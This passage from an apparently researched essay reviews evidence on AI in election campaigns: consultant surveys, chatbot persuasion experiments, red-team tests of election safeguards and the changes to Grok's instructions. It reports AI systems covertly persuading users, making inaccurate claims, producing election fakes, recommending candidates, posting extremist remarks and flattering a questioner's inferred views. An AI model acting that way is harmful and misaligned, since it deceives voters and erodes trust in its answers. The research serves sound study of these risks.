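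The argument about scruples predicts this pattern, but the consultants' stated ethics only partly support it. Large majorities in both parties disapprove of undisclosed fakes, although Republicans are 8 to 13 points less likely to call them unethical. Some of that difference may come from experience with AI. Among all consultants, 70% of daily AI users objected to the undisclosed audio, compared with 84% of the others, and more Republicans are daily users. The survey also had no question about deepfakes that attack an opponent, the kind of advertisement in which the parties differ most.

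What consultants do also often differs from what they call ethical. In a smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals, split about equally between the parties, only 12% said they always disclosed AI in material for voters, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. A third had no AI policy.

Republicans and Democrats also prefer different products. In the smaller survey, 45% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, while 82% of Democrats named Claude as their preferred model. Katie Harbath, one of the people behind the survey, suggested that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might partly explain this.

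### Why Democrats hold back

Democratic staff's worries about privacy and their own jobs are only part of the explanation. According to Axios, the Democratic National Committee has also barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, but lets them use Google's Gemini to write code and analyse data. An official said that Gemini worked well with the committee's existing tools and that staff were using AI more than before. The restriction seems more like an office software policy than a principled rejection of AI.

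Other reasons concern the party's supporters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told NPR that the main objections to the technology, its environmental footprint and its effect on workers and unions, are a bigger problem for Democrats. "We just don't have that on the right," he said. He exaggerates, since Hawley and Bannon often talk about jobs, but a candidate who depends on union volunteers has more to lose by using AI. Higher Ground Labs adds that people on the left worry about authenticity and the power of large technology companies.

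Avoiding AI can also win votes. James Talarico, the Democrat whom Ken Paxton had mocked with a deepfake, ended one of his advertisements with "Made by humans, not AI". On election day, more than half of voters told NBC News that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and these voters favoured Democrats by 64% to 34%, according to Mesa. Many of them might have voted Democratic anyway. Still, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the party plans to keep campaigning on the public's anxiety about AI.

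If Democrats avoid AI videos because avoiding them is popular, they may start using them when public opinion changes. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal and Bobic, 2026) reports that some Democrats were already urging the party to use AI content and complaining that it had been slow to follow social media trends.

Republicans also have the White House's example to follow. Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released a deepfake in which the Democrat Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Collins told critics that his team was "doing it just like the White House". A candidate can copy the party's leader without being far right.

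### Interviews in Taiwan and India

The American surveys cover two parties. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 national elections. They visited Taiwan around the January election and spoke to 35 people, mainly fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials who try to stop manipulation. In India, just after the June results, they spoke to 37, including political consultants, influencers and founders of AI companies who made political content themselves.

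The interviewers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI use was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promoted or attacked the politician.

| | Obvious AI | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes | Soft fake: India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, with religious imagery | Auth fake: a speech that the candidate has had dubbed into another language |
| Attacks | Deep roast: two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfake: a speech altered to include something controversial |

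Most of the interviewees who worked against manipulation had expected the bottom right-hand corner to contain the most examples. They saw few such deepfakes and many more examples of the other kinds. The study gives no percentages, so "few" is their impression, but they had good reason to notice deepfakes because finding them was their job.

Creators in India gave practical reasons for making it obvious that their content was AI-generated. Some feared prosecution, and one influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. Others feared for their reputation in a small industry where clients talk to each other. Both reasons support the view that actors with something to lose avoid deception, whatever their ideology. These risks don't restrain anonymous accounts or foreign operators, who can abandon one identity and take on another.

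Daepp and colleagues were more worried about uses that involve no fake politician. An Indian influencer described asking ChatGPT for many versions of the same caption, because fact-checkers notice when hundreds of accounts post identical words. The researchers call this "AIPasta", after the older habit of copying and pasting. Campaigns also tailored videos to the audience's caste and occupation. In Taiwan, accounts that seemed to be run by trolls argued fluently in several languages at once, which made foreigners harder to spot by their mistakes.

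The interviews show that political uses of AI extend beyond the Western far right, but they are less helpful for comparing parties. Some of the best examples flatter Modi, whose party is Hindu nationalist and which some scholars place on the far right, or mock his opponents. The dubbed speeches came from several candidates, and sellers of online support worked for rival parties. One interviewee hired people to post comments for her, then found that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed. But the researchers didn't recruit equal numbers from each party or measure how much each one used AI, and they interviewed no creators in Taiwan.

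### What voters think of AI

American polls offer little evidence that right-wing voters like AI. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to a Pew survey reprinted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults a year later, 52% were more concerned and only 9% more excited. Mesa puts the share of concerned Democrats at 56%, up from 46% in 2023, and that of Republicans at about half, almost unchanged from the previous year.

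*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that Democrats were now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI well. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence had fallen from 70% in 2024 to 61%. Good Morning America suggested that this was because the president was a Democrat in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. Such answers measure trust in whoever is in office at least as much as trust in AI.

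People's attitudes toward AI also don't reliably indicate how much they use it. About half of American adults use chatbots, and young adults are especially likely to use AI, but Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Republicans could likewise be slightly less worried about AI than Democrats without using it more. The polls also put everyone who leans Republican into one group, so they can't show whether MAGA Hardliners feel differently from the Reluctant Right.

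### What self-reports leave out

Campaigners have good reasons to keep quiet about using AI. A Washington Post analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. The Republican National Committee was the largest political customer, but spent only about $9,700. Consultants told the newspaper that such filings understate use, and Wilson remarked that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" Companies that sell texting bots told NPR that their clients also avoid publicity.

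A Democrat whose party campaigns against AI has more reason to hide using it than a Republican whose party celebrates it, so part of the 15-point gap among consultants could come from Democrats under-reporting their use. The pressure to hide it is probably weaker in an online questionnaire than in an interview with a reporter. Deceptive use is even harder to measure through surveys or interviews, because few people will admit to it and people who run anonymous accounts are unlikely to fill in a trade association's survey.

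Questions about how often people use AI also don't measure the scale of that use. A consultant who asks a chatbot to fix a paragraph every morning and one who runs a bot that texts thousands of voters both count as daily users.

Records of what people type into chatbots avoid some of these problems. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users mostly wanted information or help with drafting or documents, and rarely stated an opinion. The conversations aren't a representative sample, because people had agreed to share them, used a public testing site or published them by choice. Most political requests also reveal nothing about the user's views, so the data can't show whether the left or the right uses AI more.

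## Experiments on how voters respond

Campaign strategists can report that an AI tool is quick and cheap, but they rarely know how a voter would have behaved without it. Experimenters estimate this by randomly assigning people to receive either a persuasive message or a neutral or rival one. Because the groups are alike on average beforehand, any difference between them afterwards is most likely due to the message.

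A message could help an authoritarian movement in three ways. It could persuade people to support a candidate or policy they did not support before. It could mobilise people who already agree, getting them to vote, donate or sign something. It could also make people distrust all media, including accurate reports about the movement. A party in opposition needs votes, so it will care most about persuasion and mobilisation. A government with something to hide may benefit from general distrust even if it persuades nobody.

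### Chatbots that argue for candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked voters to chat with an AI model that argued for one of two leading candidates. The chats took place before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how much the AI increased the share of people who said they would vote for its candidate, compared with people whose AI supported the opponent.

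| Country | Candidate the AI supported | Increase (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney (Liberal) | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre (Conservative) | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski (centrist) | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
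| Poland | Karol Nawrocki (nationalist right) | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

The right-wing candidate gained a little more than the opponent in Canada and a little less in the United States and Poland. The intervals overlap in all three countries, so there is no clear sign that AI is more persuasive for one side. If two campaigns used such chatbots equally, their gains would largely cancel out; otherwise, the side that reached more voters would have the advantage.

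The figures exaggerate the effect a campaign could expect if only it had a chatbot, because the comparison group had just heard the case for the other candidate. Within the American groups, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. The figures also reflect how people said they would vote, which may differ from how they actually vote.

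The models differed more in accuracy. In all three countries, those supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). The researchers wrote the instructions for both sides and told the models to be truthful, so the gap can't be due to right-wing campaigners being more willing to lie. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, blame "imbalances in what the models 'know'". The models' training texts may contain more false claims in favour of right-wing candidates. Lin and colleagues also used AI to check the claims and tested its reliability, but a checker that relied on similarly unbalanced sources could exaggerate the gap. If the gap is real, a right-wing party would spread more errors than a left-wing party even if both told their chatbots to be truthful.

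### Facts, true and false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of why chatbots persuade. It covers three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions.

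Models persuaded best when researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Psychological techniques such as storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, although many people had feared it would make AI manipulation irresistible.

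The models often made inaccurate claims. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average for all the combinations tested.

But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not measurably more persuasive. This weakens the argument that far-right parties gain from having fewer scruples, at least when they use chatbots. A careful party would still be at a disadvantage if it checked every claim first, because its chatbot would make fewer claims, and the number of claims did affect persuasion.

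Another result might be more useful to extremists. The researchers trained a second model to choose the most persuasive replies from a model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. A group that the big AI companies refused to serve could therefore still have an effective chatbot.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across the experiments on political opinions, AI moved British participants by about 13 points relative to a non-political chat. Champion debaters moved them 8.3 points and professional canvassers 6.9, despite cash prizes and time to prepare. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its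 advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation. A party with few volunteers has the most to gain from AI that can do a canvasser's job, as the outsider explanation would predict.

### Outside the survey

In September 2026 the same team asked its participants for their opinions again, between five and ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one several months earlier.

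Survey experiments also pay people to sit through a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity:

1. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.
2. After four weeks, when participants had grown used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.
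3. For one group, the assistant secretly argued against the user's position on universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had the ordinary assistant.
4. After eight weeks, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

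The hidden persuasion had little effect mainly because participants seldom encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of participants still never encountered the argument. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might encounter it even less.

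The result suggests that a company would struggle to change its users' politics unnoticed, though the study covers only one topic and eight weeks. A company could also be less subtle. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Velez and colleagues expect such obvious attempts to drive users away and to be easier to regulate.

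Campaigns that text voters can have their bots start with politics, but most people ignore them. The company Vector Political had about one conversation for every hundred texts it sent. At that rate, if a campaign texted a million voters, 10,000 would talk to the bot. If each conversation raised a voter's chance of supporting the candidate by 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 500 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. If it did this in the spring and the effect faded as much as it did in Britain, perhaps 75 of those votes would be left in the autumn.

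It is also unclear whether chatbots are more persuasive than ordinary advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared people who chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people who watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. It found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive on three partisan issues. Hackenburg's team had found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text written by AI, but a professional video is probably more persuasive than a text. AI-written messages do have some effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 4,829 participants, on subjects as divisive as a ban on assault weapons.

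### Getting supporters to act

Changing people's opinions and getting them to act require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to chat with an AI model about either a real petition or a non-political topic. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. The petition chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

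The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

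A far-right party with a small but enthusiastic following might therefore gain more by mobilising its supporters than by trying to persuade everyone else. However, the petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, and signing one takes a few minutes. Marching or canvassing for a party that one's neighbours detest is a much larger commitment.

Lin and colleagues' turnout results don't suggest that the right has an advantage. In the United States, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump AI rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher out of 100 than before, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Harris AI rated theirs 2.4 points higher. In Canada, neither side's AI had a clear overall effect on its own supporters. In Poland, the AI made Trzaskowski's supporters more likely to vote but had no clear effect on Nawrocki's. Most participants already said they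 were certain or nearly certain to vote, so their ratings could not rise much. The effect could be larger among people who usually don't vote.

### Whether voters punish deception

If voters punished parties for using AI deceptively, even an unscrupulous party would have a reason not to do it. Jungherr and colleagues tested whether voters do so in a June 2024 experiment with 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some read about the same behaviour by Republicans, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the parties.

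Supporters said their own party's misconduct violated campaign norms, but they liked the party no less. This held for both Republicans and Democrats, so the experiment does not suggest that voters on the right are especially forgiving. Loyalty probably isn't the whole explanation, because independents didn't lower their ratings either. They may already have expected parties to behave like this. Opponents may have disliked the party too much for one more offence to matter.

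The test was fairly weak. Participants read a short description instead of watching a deepfake. They also rated a whole party, and most Americans made up their minds about the parties long ago. An individual candidate caught faking a video could lose more support.

A later experiment did find a penalty for using AI. In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and planned to contact people through either human campaigners or an AI chatbot. Those who read about the chatbot judged the organisation more harshly, by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.48 in Britain. They also found the contact less acceptable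 and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, but they were just as willing to take part in the conversation.

The two experiments may be compatible. The 2026 participants judged an unnamed organisation, so they had little to go on except its use of AI, while the 2024 participants judged the Democrats and the Republicans. If that explains the difference, an unknown challenger risks more by openly using AI than a well-known party does, which would give outsiders a reason to be careful with a tool that is otherwise especially useful to them.

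### Labels

Hackenburg and colleagues, in their comparison of AI with human experts, cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. The AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments also changed the minds of American, Canadian and Polish voters even though they knew it would try to.

Together with the 2026 penalty, this gives campaigns a reason not to label AI content. A campaign that labels a message honestly may lose goodwill, and the label doesn't make the argument less persuasive to the voters who read it. This would help explain why hardly any American candidates of any party label AI content, and why the AfD labels so little.

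These results concern text and chatbots. A label on a realistic video is also meant to inform viewers that the event never happened, and it might succeed at that even if the video still influenced them. A Texan who knew that James Talarico had never drawn in a Bible with crayons could still think, after watching a video of it, that he didn't take scripture seriously.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found in an experiment that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when it appeared politically biased. A chatbot might therefore be less persuasive to voters who think its maker is hostile to their side. Many American conservatives have long said that technology companies are hostile to them, which may be one reason Republican consultants like Grok much more than Democratic consultants do.

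### Distrust

The best-known experiments on deepfakes and trust are older than today's video generators. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave people unsure whether it was genuine than to deceive them, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. In 2022 John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot fakes and made them more likely to dismiss genuine political videos. Public campaigns against deepfakes could therefore cause some of the harm people fear from deepfakes.

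In another of their 2024 experiments, with 1,985 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues found that reading about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns did not change how fair people thought elections were. But it made people feel less in control of their lives and raised support for stopping AI development altogether from 29% to 38%.

Distrust doesn't always favour the same political side. A politician recorded taking a bribe can say that the recording is a deepfake, and will be more convincing in a country where people doubt everything they see. This helps anyone with a real scandal to deny, but it helps governments most, because journalists have more to uncover about them and because citizens who can't agree on what happened will struggle to organise against them. Distrust could help or hurt a far-right party in opposition. The AfD's supporters already distrust newspapers, and the party reaches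 them largely through social media, so it could lose an audience if people stopped believing what they saw there.

### The midterms as a test

In September 2026, NPR's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that nobody knew whether the advertisements would bring out voters. After the election, NPR's headline was *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). The article described "bruising losses" for Republicans, whose side had bought about 90% of the AI advertisements Deck counted. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

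The result refutes the most alarming predictions, in which AI advertisements were powerful enough to outweigh everything else in an election. It can't show that they had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. If a Republican lost by four points, for example, the advertisements might have narrowed what would have been a five-point loss, or put voters off and widened what would have been a three-point loss.

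Comparing candidates who used AI with those who didn't would not show how AI affected the result, because campaigns choose their methods. A candidate who is far behind has more reason to risk an outrageous deepfake, which would make deepfakes look like a cause of defeat. Many other things also affected the result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and roughly 98% of advertising money went to advertisements with no known AI. Some of the voters who told NBC News that AI had influenced their choice may have been reacting to data centres or job losses rather than to an advertisement.

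A proper test would assign households at random to see an attack made with AI, the same attack made with actors or photographs, or neither. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of AI, and comparing either with the third would measure the effect of the attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in an evenly divided vote, researchers would need nearly 40,000 voters in each group. Smaller experiments could still detect large effects, or changes in what people think of a candidate.

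Republican strategists told Javaid (2026), for the radio report *Postmortem of AI ads*, that campaigns were still learning and had much left to try. Javaid said that data gathered during the campaign would help AI companies aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. The experiments give little reason to expect much from rewriting the message for each audience. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and the British experiments put the gain at less than half a point. The data may be more useful for finding supporters who seldom vote, because a campaign needs only to mobilise them.

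## Tests of what AI models will write, draw and favour

Most of the campaigns and chatbots described so far run on models from a handful of companies. If those models drew nationalist pictures especially well, or refused one side's requests more often than the other's, some parties would have an advantage unrelated to their budgets or scruples. An owner or government that could change what a model favours could also influence everyone who uses it. Researchers have looked for both effects by giving models controlled inputs and comparing the outputs.

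### Redrawing far-right images

Crichton and Torres (2026), in *Re-generating hate*, tested image models on the far right's own material. They drew on examples from the 2023 Dublin riots and the 2024 unrest that followed the Southport stabbings in England. The experiment had three steps:

1. They collected extremist images from Telegram and X.
2. They turned the images into text descriptions that could serve as prompts.
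3. They gave the descriptions to commercial image models, which drew new pictures.

The models often removed the most explicit signs of hatred, but the ideological slant of the originals survived, sometimes in a different form. Crichton and Torres conclude that commercial image models and far-right imagery have an affinity that comes from biases and visual tendencies built into the models.

However, part of that slant may have come from the descriptions. Suppose an original shows dark-skinned men threatening a blond child under a racist slogan, and the description mentions all of this. A model that draws everything except the slogan has filtered out one element and otherwise followed instructions. If the description mentioned only "some men" and "a child", and the model still made the men dark-skinned and the child blond, the bias would be the model's own. Testing socialist or green posters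 the same way would also help. If they too lost their harshest details but kept their message, the affinity would be with propaganda in general.

A party that wants votes may still find the cleaned-up pictures more useful than the originals, because it can post them without embarrassment. Roland Meyer has a similar worry about ideological messages in harmless-looking styles.

Unlike a newspaper cartoon, an AI-generated picture can also be passed off as an objective prediction. An AFP report published by TRT World describes AI-generated videos of European cities in which immigrants have "replaced" white people, like the one of Milan that Silvia Sardone shared. Popular chatbots can produce such videos quickly despite the companies' safeguards. Far-right politicians who share them falsely suggest that AI has predicted this future objectively.

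### Election safeguards

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the safeguards of popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. Its researchers posed as people who believed in election conspiracies and put false claims to six chatbots, such as that voting machines were rigged. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six rejected the claims, even under pressure. They were less reliable on details, with a factual error in a third of the responses and either an inaccuracy or a bad citation in half. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, discussed the results in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

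ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reached a similar result. No model affirmed more than 4% of misleading election claims, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%.

The safeguards on images were much weaker. Every tool that the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes, including an invented raid on people registering voters and a government memo claiming that millions on the electoral rolls had no right to vote. Most chatbots failed to identify the fakes as AI-generated, even ones they had made themselves. In October, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now responded to such requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make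 in April.

Image safeguards were already weak in 2024, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of its tests.

The Brennan Center's researchers asked several chatbots to help produce deceptive text in bulk. Most refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, complied after generating a warning that some of the material could lead to civil unrest.

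These tests don't show that the tools favour the right. The researchers asked for evidence of voter fraud, and Norden says the Trump administration itself spreads false information about elections. The chatbots' text responses therefore hindered claims that mainly help one side, while their images helped anyone who wanted to support those claims. But the researchers didn't also ask for fakes that a dishonest Democrat might want, such as images of police turning away black voters. The tools might have produced those just as readily, which would make them useful to liars in either party.

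Chatbots also recommend candidates. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) describes a study by the campaign group Ekō in which Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all did so before Brazil's elections, violating electoral law. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the same behaviour before the American midterms. A recommendation could affect a vote more directly than a fake photograph, but it helps a movement only if chatbots recommend that movement's candidates unusually often.

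### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is the best-documented example of an owner changing a chatbot's politics. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation. The company can change these instructions quickly and cheaply because doing so doesn't require retraining the model.

The newsletter item *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* describes two early changes to Grok. In February 2025, an xAI engineer told Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, another change led to Grok's "white genocide" remarks, and xAI said an employee had made that change without authorisation. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompt and prevent further unauthorised changes.

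xAI's next changes to Grok followed public complaints by Musk. In June Grok wrote in reply to a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. According to Fortune (2025), by early July xAI had instructed Grok to assume that some media information was biased and to give "politically incorrect" answers.

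The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test of these changes. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok did not choose under the May prompt but named the left under the July prompt.

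By July 11 the updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is strong evidence that xAI's instructions changed the political slant of Grok's answers, and that they were a clumsy way to do it.

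On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts, took the chatbot offline for a time and apologised. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said an update on the evening of July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions for interpreting users' posts and was live for 16 hours. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". The Decoder links them to the instruction to be politically incorrect.

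All three explanations could be true. Old instructions could have made Grok imitate the extremists it was answering, and permission to be politically incorrect could have weakened the training that normally prevents such replies. Outsiders can't determine how much each contributed, because xAI has published its system prompts but very little about how it trains the model. The apology and the shutdown suggest xAI didn't want a Nazi chatbot. The episode shows how badly an owner's political adjustments can go wrong, which is a different problem from an owner getting the propaganda he wants.

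An owner's views can also influence a model's answers without an explicit instruction. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that Grok 4 searched for Musk's own posts when users asked about topics such as immigration and abortion. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself, so the behaviour probably did not come from the system prompt alone. The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) told the model to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions, but such instructions do not necessarily stop a model from relying on its owner's opinions.

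Turkey restricted access to Grok that July, but did so because the chatbot had insulted President Erdoğan. Governments that regulate chatbots may be protecting the public or themselves, and this restriction benefited a head of state.

### Grok's politics after 2025

In March 2026, Musk was promoting a new version, Grok 4.20, as "BASED", an internet term of approval for people who defy political correctness. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reports that Musk and other X users were posting comparisons with its rivals. In June, the Washington Post tested a later version and five other models, and Schaul (2026) published the results in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political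 questions*.

| Model | Company | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. On trans rights, its position was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning answers twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

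*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models using role play instead of direct questions. The models responded to 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, and other AI models scored the responses from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

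Khetan and Khetan also gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, which the judges scored at about 16, so zero was not neutral on this scale. Relative to that score, Claude was 9 points to the left and Grok was 23 points to the right, about as far as the most left-leaning model was to the left. A single balanced response is a rough reference point, but using it makes Grok look less centrist and most of its rivals less left-wing.

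xAI's model also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. A classifier estimated whether the author of each sentence supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats'. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, the apparent lean of the author rose about twice as steeply with the politician's own conservatism. The most liberal politicians therefore got biographies further to the left, and the most conservative got ones further to the right.

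Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates ideology and doesn't favour a party, but some of their results leave room for doubt. In Republicans' biographies, only the signs of a conservative author increased, while in Democrats' biographies the signs of a liberal author and of a conservative one increased by about the same amount. This could mean that the Republicans' biographies became more sympathetic and the Democrats' became both more sympathetic and more critical. The classifier can't settle this, because it doesn't reliably distinguish describing a politician's views from sharing them.

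They found no sign of special treatment for Musk's candidates. The 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 got a slightly larger shift to the right than 31 others in contested races, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether other models lean left

American conservatives have complained for years that chatbots are left-wing, and Fox News reports that media watchdogs point to ties between the Democratic Party and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most tests find that chatbots lean left, but the meaning of this result is disputed because researchers usually measure the lean with questionnaires designed for people.

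Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models partly tailor their answers to what the questioner seems to want. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and changed only what the questioner said about themselves.

| Questioner | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
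|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

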